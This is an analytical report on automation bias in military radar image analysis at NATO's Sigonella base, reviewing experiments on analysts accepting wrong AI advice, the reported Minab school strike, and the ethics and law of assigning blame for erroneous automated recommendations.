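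This is the published experiment most like radar exploitation, because trained military staff searched long, cluttered images for rare objects. If analysts did equally well in the earlier example, where the software flagged 36 of 40 tanks and 100 other objects, they would accept about 28 of the tanks and 27 of the other objects. The share of correct flags would rise from 26% to 51%, but almost half of the reported tanks would still be something else, and 12 of the 40 real tanks would be missing from the report. Analysts at Sigonella might do better, because they can also compare the radar image with other sources, which the sonar operators could not do.

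Smith and colleagues also kept the operators awake for more than 24 hours and repeated the test during the night and the next morning. The tired operators still found about 79% of the targets, but their confidence was a less reliable sign of whether they were right. Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect an object. The operators always had the software when they were tired, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped them maintain their performance.

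### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

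Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a moderate amount and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand AI. However, the rate of changing answers by itself does not measure automation bias, because some changes corrected a mistake.

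Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI.

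The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues class 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians' as algorithm aversion. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 × 5 × 4/9). The 44% therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were right from the start and had nothing to change.

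These results are better evidence that people accept wrong advice than of how often analysts would accept it. A radar image is harder to read than a drawing of an aircraft, but an analyst usually has more than ten seconds. The experiment also covers only errors of commission, because every recommendation gave the participant an answer to accept or reject.

People seem to defer to other people about as much as they defer to AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 adults 80 faces and asked whether each was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction from an AI or a human, and half of the predictions were wrong. On average, participants agreed with 17.9 of the AI's 40 wrong predictions and 16.7 of the humans', not a significant difference. An earlier group with no predictions had misjudged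 about a third of the faces, or 13 in 40, so wrong AI advice may account for only about five of the 18 errors. Because people also defer to each other, a second analyst who already knows the first one's answer isn't an independent check.

### Does experience protect analysts?

Radiologists, who also search difficult images, provide some of the best evidence on the effect of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, with and without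 AI. The brain-scan figures below cover cases in which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans judged normal, no AI | Brain scans judged normal, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
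| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging. Nine of the experiments it reviewed found automation bias and four did not, and all four of those tested specialists on their own kind of work. Several of the others paid members of the public to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

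Results from experiments on members of the public are especially hard to apply to radar. According to *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people need several hundred practice trials to master finding military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. An experienced analyst at Sigonella should do better than most of the people in these experiments, but a newly trained one might perform more like the inexperienced radiologists.

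### Tanks that the software does not mark

Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to look. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes research on such errors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. People recruited online looked at images of ten letters and had to say whether one of the letters was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. A simulated program drew a box around any letter it identified as a T. The experimenters varied the program's accuracy from 50% to 95%.

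Participants were much worse at finding a T that the program had missed than at rejecting a box around the wrong letter. They had to examine only one letter to reject a box, but might have to examine all ten to find an unmarked T. An analyst checking a radar image may have to examine thousands of objects. Sixty per cent of the images in the experiment contained a target, but tanks are much rarer in most radar images, and rare targets are harder to detect.

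The participants also became less likely to notice the program's errors as it became more accurate. Suppose analysts catch 80% of the errors when a program is wrong 10% of the time, but only 40% when it is wrong 2% of the time. Uncaught errors would still fall, from 2% of outputs to 1.2%. NATO should therefore choose the more accurate program, but it shouldn't assume that analysts will catch the same share of its mistakes.

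An analyst may even take the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing is there. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating medical software, calls this "AI omission trust" and predicts that it grows as users trust a system more. Ranking can also draw attention away from an object. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's best match. Similarly, an analyst may open every image but only glance at the tank at the bottom of the queue.

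### What helps?

Analysts could record their own answer before they see the software's. Everybody in the aircraft experiments did this, and the cadets then gave way to wrong AI advice only about one time in twelve, but the civilians did so almost one time in five. No group saw the advice first, so these experiments can't show how much the order helped. An analyst who must first search the whole image unaided also saves little work by using the software, so the force might require analysts to answer first only for a random sample of images and for reports that support targeting.

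Telling analysts how often the software is wrong has had mixed results. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people, most of them students, to find mines in sonar images. They changed the software's false-alarm rate from 12% to 24% or the reverse, and told only half of the participants the rate. Those who did not know it reported mines more readily when the software raised more false alarms. Those who knew it were more consistent in how readily they reported mines, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. People working with the software were right 81% or 82% of the time, no better than the software alone (83%) or people working alone after some practice (84%).

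Warning people about the software may not change what they do. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The West Point cadets did respond to such information, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. This did not help them, because the adviser described this way was wrong as often as the other one. In real work, such a description would help only if it were true, and a confidence score would help only if it were accurate.

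Explanations can also backfire. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected products for faults with software that could highlight where it had found one. The highlights improved their performance when the AI was right, but worsened it or made no difference when the AI was wrong. The experimenters saw little over-reliance, but suspect this was because their AI was so unreliable. A highlight on a radar image shows the analyst where to look, but not whether the bright spots there belong to a tank or a decoy.

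Training looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets had studied both AI and military decision-making, but they also scored 77% in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52% and took the test three years later, so Kahn and colleagues can't establish that training made the difference. The one experiment with intelligence analysts, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), found that 30 minutes of training made US government analysts better at distinguishing real photographs from AI-generated ones. They learned quickly, but the experiment did not test whether they would reject a wrong answer from software. Training for the Phoenix should include the software's own past mistakes, especially missed vehicles.

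Instructions can make a difference too. In one of Matzen and colleagues' experiments, participants caught more of the targets the program missed when the instructions stressed correctly identifying images without a target. The force could similarly make analysts responsible for searching a share of the unmarked ground, not just for checking the software's marks.

Analysts also need time, and they need rejecting an answer to take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took more work. If an analyst can accept a "tank" label with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, more false labels will probably get through. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers to match AI advice 3.5 percentage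 points more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with more hidden features.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to press reports, 123 children died, while a UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 deaths in total. The operation was American rather than NATO's, but its staff used the Maven Smart System, which NATO has also bought from Palantir.

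Most of the public account comes from officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what they said. The school's site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances dividing the site from the compound. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the warning never reached the people preparing the strike.

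Analysts also had little time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said the order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for choosing targets, and that the military had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The role of AI is disputed. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the error. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision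 and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, also said that people have the final authority over what to attack.

Neither the officials' account nor the UN mission's finding, as the press has reported them, settles whether an AI system chose the school as a target. The New Indian Express points out that the Pentagon has not published its full investigation, although some other news reports present the officials' account as the Pentagon's findings. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* notes that Washington denies the claims.

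The old database entry would have been wrong with or without AI. But if the officials are right about the staff's expectations, this was an error of omission, because people took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean the entry was up to date. Palantir says that finding such problems was not its job. The staff may have believed that the software was checking the data when nobody was. The case also shows that catching a mistake isn't enough, since an analyst apparently caught this one seven years earlier and the correction went into the wrong system.

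### When would it be fair to blame the analyst?

Of the five conditions for blame, an analyst who approves a wrong output is least likely to meet those of knowledge and freedom.

An analyst who mistook a bus for a tank has no excuse if the radar image clearly showed a bus, or if a satellite photograph of the bus was open on the next screen. If the image was ambiguous and there was no second source, the analyst could not have known it was a bus. But the analyst could still have recognized the ambiguity, and might deserve blame for writing "tank" instead of "vehicle, possibly a tank".

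Accepting one false alarm is weak evidence that an analyst was careless, since trained operators in the sonar experiment accepted about a quarter of the false alarms. A fairer test would be to give the same image and the software's answer to ten other analysts, mixed in with their ordinary work and without telling them what happened afterwards. If nine of them reject the answer, the first analyst probably should have too. If only three do, the mistake was one that competent analysts usually make.

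When the software fails to mark a tank, the analyst's orders matter. An analyst ordered only to check the software's marks had no particular reason to search elsewhere. If the analyst was also ordered to search some of the unmarked ground and had time to do so, but skipped it, they could have found the tank.

Freedom depends on whether the analyst could really have said no. Suppose a superior wants all 136 flags from the earlier example checked within an hour. That leaves 26 seconds for each, too little time to find a satellite photograph and compare it. The analyst is not free to check the flags properly and shouldn't take the blame for missing what a proper check would have found. The same is true if the analyst needs a superior's permission to reject an answer and the superior routinely refuses.

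Even under that pressure, analysts can usually be honest about how much they checked. An analyst who has time to examine only 30 of the 136 flags can send the other 106 on as "unchecked". Marking all 136 as validated would be the analyst's own wrongdoing, unless a superior ordered it, because the commander would then rely on 106 checks that never happened.

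## Who is to blame when an automated recommendation is wrong?

If an analyst had a fair excuse for approving a wrong recommendation, the blame may belong to someone else or to nobody. Philosophers have defended nearly every possible answer, including the machine, its designers, the commander and the whole organisation. For recognition software like the system at Sigonella, the best candidate for blame is usually whoever decided to rely on it in conditions where nobody had tested it, and they may have decided this years before the mistake.

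Andersen and Olsen misstate two of the four positions they list at the start of their thesis. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible, but they write that he holds autonomous weapons themselves responsible. Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, predicts that people will blame robots but doesn't claim that they would be right to. Andersen and Olsen write that Hellström would put the blame on the robot.

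### Why nobody might be to blame

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The paper argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had other options. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and this settles who had control. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

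A machine that learns in service fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records how difficult each kind of terrain was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly, but the vehicle's choice of route depended on experience it gathered on Mars. Neither person had enough control, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either. He expects more cases like this because people find such machines too useful to give up.

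Another of Matthias's examples is closer to radar analysis. A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, and its designers have set it to raise false alarms rather than miss a cancer. Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places without an expert, and nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert. His argument doesn't fully apply to Sigonella, where software can save an analyst time just by showing where to look. But the more of the analysts' time NATO expects the software to save, the less time they will have to check it.

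Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be tried for the crime. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever sent it into battle. If the weapon made a choice that the programmers could neither predict nor control, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

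The commanding officer accepts some risk of error, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He also rules out blaming the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

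The Phoenix is unarmed, but Sparrow also extends the problem of responsibility to software that gives advice. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire, yet rely on a display in which software has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the marks are wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result. A commander who reads a report from Sigonella is in much the same position.

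Sparrow's full argument requires a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and values, which recognition software does not have. Matthias's argument requires only that nobody can adequately predict or control what the program does. A neural network partly fits that description even if it stops learning before it enters service. Engineers can't tell what it has learned by reading its internal numbers, so they have to test it on examples to find its errors.

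### Knowing the error rate but not the error

Who is to blame depends largely on whether people must be able to foresee a particular mistake to be responsible for it, or only the risk of such mistakes. In a footnote about lifts that learn, Matthias says he doesn't think statistics help to settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of the lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will.

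Known failure rates seem to help assign blame in other cases. A bus company may know that one in a thousand of its brakes will fail without knowing which. If it could have replaced the brakes cheaply but sent the buses out anyway, we would blame it for a resulting crash.

Suppose the force lets software send 1,000 reports that no analyst has read, and tests have shown that 5% of such reports are wrong. The officer who allows this should expect about 50 wrong reports and is responsible for accepting them. Whether the officer deserves blame depends partly on the alternative. If analysts would have made 80 mistakes with the same images, accepting 50 may be the right decision. In that case, there may be nobody to blame for a particular error, as when a careful analyst makes an honest mistake. If nobody measured the error rate, the officer is to blame for not finding out.

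A gap in responsibility remains when software fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. In radar recognition, such failures should be less common than they might seem, because published tests already show that programs lose much of their accuracy in new surroundings and at new viewing angles. Neither a developer nor a buyer can call a failure under those conditions unforeseeable.

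Other critics reject the idea of the gap itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent picture of these weapons. It is odd to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but could not be responsible for any of them. Sparrow partly answers this with the example of child soldiers, who make real choices without being fully responsible for them. But a program that sorts radar echoes into "tank" and "bus" is much further from making a real choice than a child is.

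Some philosophers go further and argue that responsibility is abundant, because so many people contribute to what a machine does. This is a useful correction, but people can contribute without doing anything wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps: blame, moral accountability, public accountability, and people's active responsibility for preventing harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For instance, NATO could find the right person to blame for a wrong report and still never explain to the public what happened.

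Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson argued in 2014 that people treated a robot's autonomy as a black box. Engineers and their customers decide what a machine may do without approval, and they can negotiate who is responsible for it during design. On this view, a gap in responsibility at Sigonella would suggest that the design work was unfinished, since somebody has to choose whether the software can send a report without an analyst. The argument is convincing for foreseeable problems, but it helps less when the person named in the design lacks the time or information to do what the design assumes.

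### Can the software share the blame?

Andersen and Olsen suggest that smarter recognition software would move responsibility away from the analyst and "perhaps towards the technology itself". Of the works in their reference list, *Sharing moral responsibility with robots* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson, 2008) comes closest to this idea. It treats responsibility as a tool that society uses to regulate behaviour. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson see reason to call a system "responsible" for a task, at least to some degree, if it learns from experience and handles the task intelligently. They still require the producer to make sure that the system works properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, and they call for further safety measures for other circumstances.

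Calling a machine responsible for a task describes the division of work well. A smoke alarm is responsible for waking the family in the same sense. If it fails to sound during a fire, people ask who made it, who installed it and who took out the battery, rather than resenting the alarm. One of van de Poel's conditions for blame is the capacity to act responsibly, and having a task does not give a machine that capacity.

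Hellström is more interested in whom people will blame than in whom they should blame. He defines "autonomous power" as the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that something can perform on its own. A landmine explodes on its own but has very little autonomous power because it can do nothing else. Hellström expects people to hold robots more responsible as this power grows. He cites a 1995 study in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions about radiation treatment and job applicants. However, he warns that the inclination to blame a machine does not justify blaming it, and that people might blame machines to escape responsibility themselves.

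The unarmed Global Hawk falls outside Hellström's main subject, but one of his examples applies to software that gives advice. Most people would not hold a cruise missile responsible. He thinks this might change if the missile talked to the commander in flight and suggested a new target. People could blame software that writes fluent intelligence reports in the same way, although its fluency is no evidence that it understands the consequences of a wrong report.

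He also suggests that "punishing" a robot might make sense if it changed its behaviour in response to praise and blame. Engineers already do something slightly similar when they retrain a network on its mistakes, but that is closer to repairing it, because the network doesn't have to understand that it did anything wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether a future machine could be responsible. Porter's doctoral thesis argues that present systems do not qualify but that later ones might. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with all the necessary abilities would lack the right kind of autonomy because of its history. Neither view supports blaming the software at Sigonella.

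### The designers

According to Andersen and Olsen, Samir Chopra and Laurence White (2011) would hold only designers and producers responsible, to encourage ethical development. This summary should be treated with some caution, since Chopra and White's book is better known for proposing that the law treat automated programs as agents of the people who use them. The position is still worth testing, because the developer can often do the most to prevent errors.

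The difficulty is the word "solely". If Terma told NATO that it had tested its software only on open ground, and the force then used it to search a forest, the force would have taken on the risk, by Sparrow's reasoning. But the warning would have to be specific. If the manual said only that results "may contain errors", nobody would know from it to keep the software away from forests. If Terma knew about the weakness and didn't disclose it, Terma would be to blame.

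Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, is more lenient. He argues that developers and testers who act in good faith fix the errors they know about, and that nobody can be blamed for failing to fix a problem nobody knew about. This argument leaves out problems they should have known about. The Phoenix often views the ground at a very shallow angle, and a developer who never tested the software at such angles would be at fault for not knowing how badly it performed there.

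### The commander and the organisation

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem. It already assigns responsibility for actions that involve many people, and it could do the same when a machine is also involved.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept a prestigious office on the condition of taking the blame for what a machine does, even with no other connection to its actions. This would guarantee that somebody answers for each mistake. It might also prevent some mistakes, because an officer who will be blamed for the software's errors has a good reason to ask how many it makes.

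But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a friend agrees to take the penalty for your speeding offence, you are still the one who was speeding. It is fair to blame the office-holder for accepting the post without asking to see the test results, or for leaving the software running after a clear warning, but only if the post comes with the power to get those results and switch the software off. Without that power, the arrangement makes someone accountable but risks the unfair punishment that worried Sparrow.

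Sometimes the organisation is at fault even though each member has an excuse. Suppose Terma's engineers know that their software performs poorly over woodland, and planners at Sigonella know that the next flight will cover woodland, but nobody has the job of putting the two facts together. Neither group knows enough to prevent the mistake. Something similar apparently happened before the Minab strike, when an analyst's correction went into a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

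It is reasonable to blame an organisation for this, and Hellström points out that people already blame companies separately from their staff. An organisation can also change its procedures and compensate victims, which a single analyst can't. In the woodland example, however, a company and a military unit each hold part of the knowledge, and the NATO procurement agency that manages the programme is a third body, so each could blame the others. An individual may also be at fault, such as a manager who heard that nobody was comparing test conditions with flight plans and did nothing.

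Hellström considers spreading responsibility more widely, across society. People accept deaths on the road because they value road travel, and they rarely blame anyone for setting the speed limit. The comparison is weaker for military surveillance. Most people who face the dangers of traffic also benefit from it, but someone who lives near a suspected target may bear the risk of NATO's software without benefiting from it.

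### Blame for the nearest human

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame, even if that person barely controlled it, and the system's reputation survives. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Holland Michel, citing Elish's 2019 paper, argues that it is unreasonable to blame users for errors they could not have detected. He also mentions the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In his account, people were blamed, often for political reasons, for failing to respond properly to technical failures that nobody had anticipated.

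At Sigonella, the analyst is the person most likely to be blamed for the system's errors. An investigator can easily find out who approved a report on a given night, but it is much harder to establish who chose the confidence threshold several years earlier, or why. Requiring a person to approve every output can make this worse, because that person can be blamed for errors they may not have had time to check for. Holland Michel therefore warns against assuming that a human "in the loop" ensures accountability. He also counts blaming the wrong person as a failure of accountability, and adds that a technology can reduce accidental harm while making it less likely that the right person is held responsible for the harm that still occurs.

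Elish's warning doesn't excuse an analyst who had the time and evidence to catch the error but didn't look.

### People whose choices are easy to overlook

According to Müller and colleagues, people commonly blame a system's failure on "design faults" or "user error". People who neither design the system nor use it day to day can also cause a wrong recommendation.

People still have to label the training images by hand, as Schraagen (2024) points out in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. If they label a bus as a tank often enough, the network will learn to do the same. A labeller who had a blurred radar image, no training and no button for "unsure" has a good excuse. Whoever hired untrained labellers and left out the button has no such excuse, because reading radar images takes hundreds of practice trials to learn.

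The integrators fit the software into the analysts' existing work. Müller and colleagues describe them as translators who tell developers how people will use the system and make sure users can interpret and question what it displays. Suppose Terma's program produces an uncalibrated score of 0.86, and an integrator labels it on the screen as "86% chance of a tank". The program has done what Terma promised, and the analyst has read the screen correctly. The mistake is in the label, and the integrator should have asked what the number meant.

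The officials who accept the system into service can refuse it until somebody has tested it on the kinds of images the force will collect. If they accept a test on easy images because the deadline is close, they share the blame for later errors that a proper test would have revealed. NAGSMA, which ordered Terma's software, has since closed, so it is harder to ask its officials to explain any mistakes they may have made. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, urges armed forces to define who validates an AI system, who approves its use, who monitors it and who acts on its output.

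The tools that Terma plans to supply would let users retrain the software themselves. Suppose analysts at Sigonella add images of a new missile launcher, and the retrained program finds the launcher but mistakes buses for tanks more often than before. Terma can say it never delivered this version, and the analysts can say that all the images they added were correct.

Matthias describes a similar pattern, in which control passes from the programmer to the environment where a machine learns. Nobody decided what the Mars vehicle in his example would learn from each stretch of ground, but retraining at Sigonella would be deliberate, and the people doing it could test the result. If they put the new version into service without repeating the old tests, they are the first candidates for blame. Terma would share the blame if its tool made those tests easy to skip and gave no warning.

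### A safe bridge and a costly detour

Andersen and Olsen describe a hypothetical case in which an analyst studies drone images and reports that a bridge is too dangerous for allied troops. A commander on the ground leads the troops around it. The detour takes so long that they miss a critical moment in the operation, and people die as a result. The bridge turns out to have been safe. Andersen and Olsen say that the force would look for whoever made the mistake, but the person in charge would remain responsible.

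If the report gave a 30% chance of an ambush at the bridge, the bridge should turn out to be safe seven times out of ten, so finding it safe does not prove that anyone made a mistake. For a clear case of error, suppose the report stated as fact that six tanks were covering the bridge, and they were really six parked buses.

The table applies van de Poel's five conditions to three versions of the case. In the first, an analyst identified the vehicles without recognition software. In the second, software marked them as tanks and an analyst approved the marks. In the third, software wrote and sent the report, and nobody at Sigonella read it. Everyone listed has the capacity to act responsibly, and the software never does. The table assumes people acted freely unless it mentions pressure.

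| Person or body | Analyst's own reading | Software's marks, approved by an analyst | Software's report, read by nobody at Sigonella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | To blame if the buses were recognisable, or if the analyst left out real doubts | The same, but with a better excuse if the score was misleading or there was no time to check | Not to blame, having contributed nothing |
| Mission director | To blame for rushing the analyst or refusing a second look without good reason | The same, and for demanding approvals faster than anyone could check | To blame only if the director had the authority to stop the report and a reason to doubt it |
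| Commander on the ground | Accountable for the detour; to blame for ignoring stated doubts or contrary evidence | The same, with a better excuse if the report did not mention the software | The same, and for not requesting a check despite knowing that nobody had read the report and having time to ask |
| Developer | No contribution | To blame for skipping obvious tests or hiding a known weakness | The same, with no analyst in between to catch the error |
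| Procurement agency | No contribution | To blame for accepting the software without a relevant test | The same, but not for the missing analyst if it bought the software only as an aid |
| Officer who allows unread reports | No such decision | No such decision | To blame for giving permission without good evidence that the reports were reliable enough |

Even without recognition software, there may be nobody to blame. If the image was so misleading that any competent analyst would have seen six tanks, the analyst did nothing wrong, and the commander on the ground made a reasonable decision based on a reasonable report. People died because of the detour, but a bad result alone does not meet the condition of wrongdoing.

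An analyst who approves the software's marks can examine the image but may not know how often the software confuses buses with tanks. The developer and the procurement agency should know that error rate, but they have never seen the image. If the marks are wrong, the analyst still contributed to the mistake, because they could have rejected them. To judge how much blame the analyst deserves, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen and how long the analyst had to look at it.

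The mission director's responsibility is harder to judge because the force has not published what the director may decide alone. If the director can hold back a report, sending a doubtful one is partly the director's choice. If not, the director may have had no more influence on the report than the pilot did.

If nobody at Sigonella reads the report, only people who acted earlier could have prevented the mistake there. They could have known how the software performed on similar images. Suppose tests had shown that it mistook one bus in five for a tank at long range. An officer who let it send such reports without anyone reading them, with no pressing need, would have taken a serious risk with other people's lives and would deserve blame, even though the officer could not have predicted the error about these six buses.

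The commander on the ground is accountable for the detour in all three versions, because the changes at Sigonella don't affect who gave the order. But the commander's excuse for believing the report differs between versions. An analyst's approval gives some reason to think a person looked for alternatives. A commander who doesn't know the analyst is gone may trust an unread report just as much, which is a reason to blame whoever left out that information.

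The unread report could have been wrong even if everyone had done their job. The developer could have tested the software at the right angles and in similar surroundings, the software could have made fewer mistakes than analysts did, and the officer could have set a sensible limit on its use. The software could still have mistaken the buses for tanks because of an unusual pattern of echoes that nobody had reason to expect. It would then be unfair to blame anyone involved, but the commander would still have to explain the detour, and the force would still have to find out whether other reports contained the same mistake.

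## Who would be answerable in law?

Suppose a NATO member bombs six vehicles because a report from Sigonella identified them as tanks, and they turn out to be buses carrying civilians. The member state would bear the most legal responsibility, because its forces carried out the attack. NATO might share the responsibility, but the victims' families would struggle to find a court that could hear a claim against it. A criminal conviction would be unlikely, since the relevant war crimes require intent and everyone involved believed the buses were tanks.

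### NATO and its member states

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on when an international organisation is responsible for breaking international law. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), is not a treaty, but courts have used it as a guide. Under the articles, an organisation is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

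An organisation is responsible for what its own organs and agents do in their official work, whatever their rank. Responsibility is harder to assign for soldiers on loan from a country, because that country usually keeps the power to discipline and prosecute them. Under Article 7, responsibility for their conduct depends on who had "effective control" over it. In the UN mission in Somalia in the 1990s, for example, some national contingents asked their own governments before carrying out the UN commander's orders, so it would be hard to attribute those contingents' conduct to the UN.

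Courts have disagreed about what kind of control makes a state or an international organisation responsible for troops' actions. In 2007 the European human rights court in Strasbourg attributed the actions of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the UN because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control", although NATO directed the troops' operations. In 2011 a Dutch appeal court held the Netherlands responsible for its peacekeepers' part in the deaths of three Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica, because the Dutch authorities had been able to prevent the men's removal from the peacekeepers' compound. The court also considered that the same act might be attributable to both a state and the UN.

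An analyst at Sigonella works in a NATO unit on tasks that NATO headquarters assigns. Under the effective-control test, a wrong report would probably be NATO's act even if a German sergeant wrote it. A bombing that followed from the report would be the act of the state whose officers chose the target and ordered the attack, unless NATO commanders directed it.

Mistaking a bus for a tank does not in itself break international law. An attack based on that mistake may break it if the attackers failed to check their target properly. If they made every check they could, possibly no one has broken the law, even though civilians have died.

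If the attack was unlawful, NATO could be responsible for assisting it. The 2011 articles cover an organisation that helps a state to break international law, and their Part Five covers a state that helps an organisation. The Commission's 2001 articles on states contain a similar rule for one state that helps another, for instance by supplying intelligence. Under all these rules, the helper must know the circumstances that make the act unlawful. Staff who honestly believed that the buses were tanks did not have that knowledge. The answer could be different if staff at Sigonella kept sending reports to a state that they knew was bombing every flagged vehicle without checking. Lawyers disagree about whether that knowledge would be enough or the helper must also intend to assist the violation.

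Membership of NATO does not make all 32 countries responsible for the alliance's mistakes. Under Article 62, a member is responsible for an organisation's unlawful act only if it has accepted responsibility towards the victim or led the victim to rely on its responsibility.

### Could the families sue NATO?

NATO has broad protection from lawsuits. The Ottawa Agreement of 1951, which the Government of Canada's *Privileges and Immunities (North Atlantic Treaty Organisation) Act* (1985) reproduces, gives the organisation and its property immunity from "every form of legal process" unless NATO waives it in a particular case. NATO's military headquarters are instead covered by the Paris Protocol of 1952, which allows a supreme headquarters to be a defendant. Dutch courts still granted SHAPE immunity when a company sued it over fuel for the war in Afghanistan. The families would therefore have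 to argue about which treaty applied to the force at Sigonella before a judge considered the buses.

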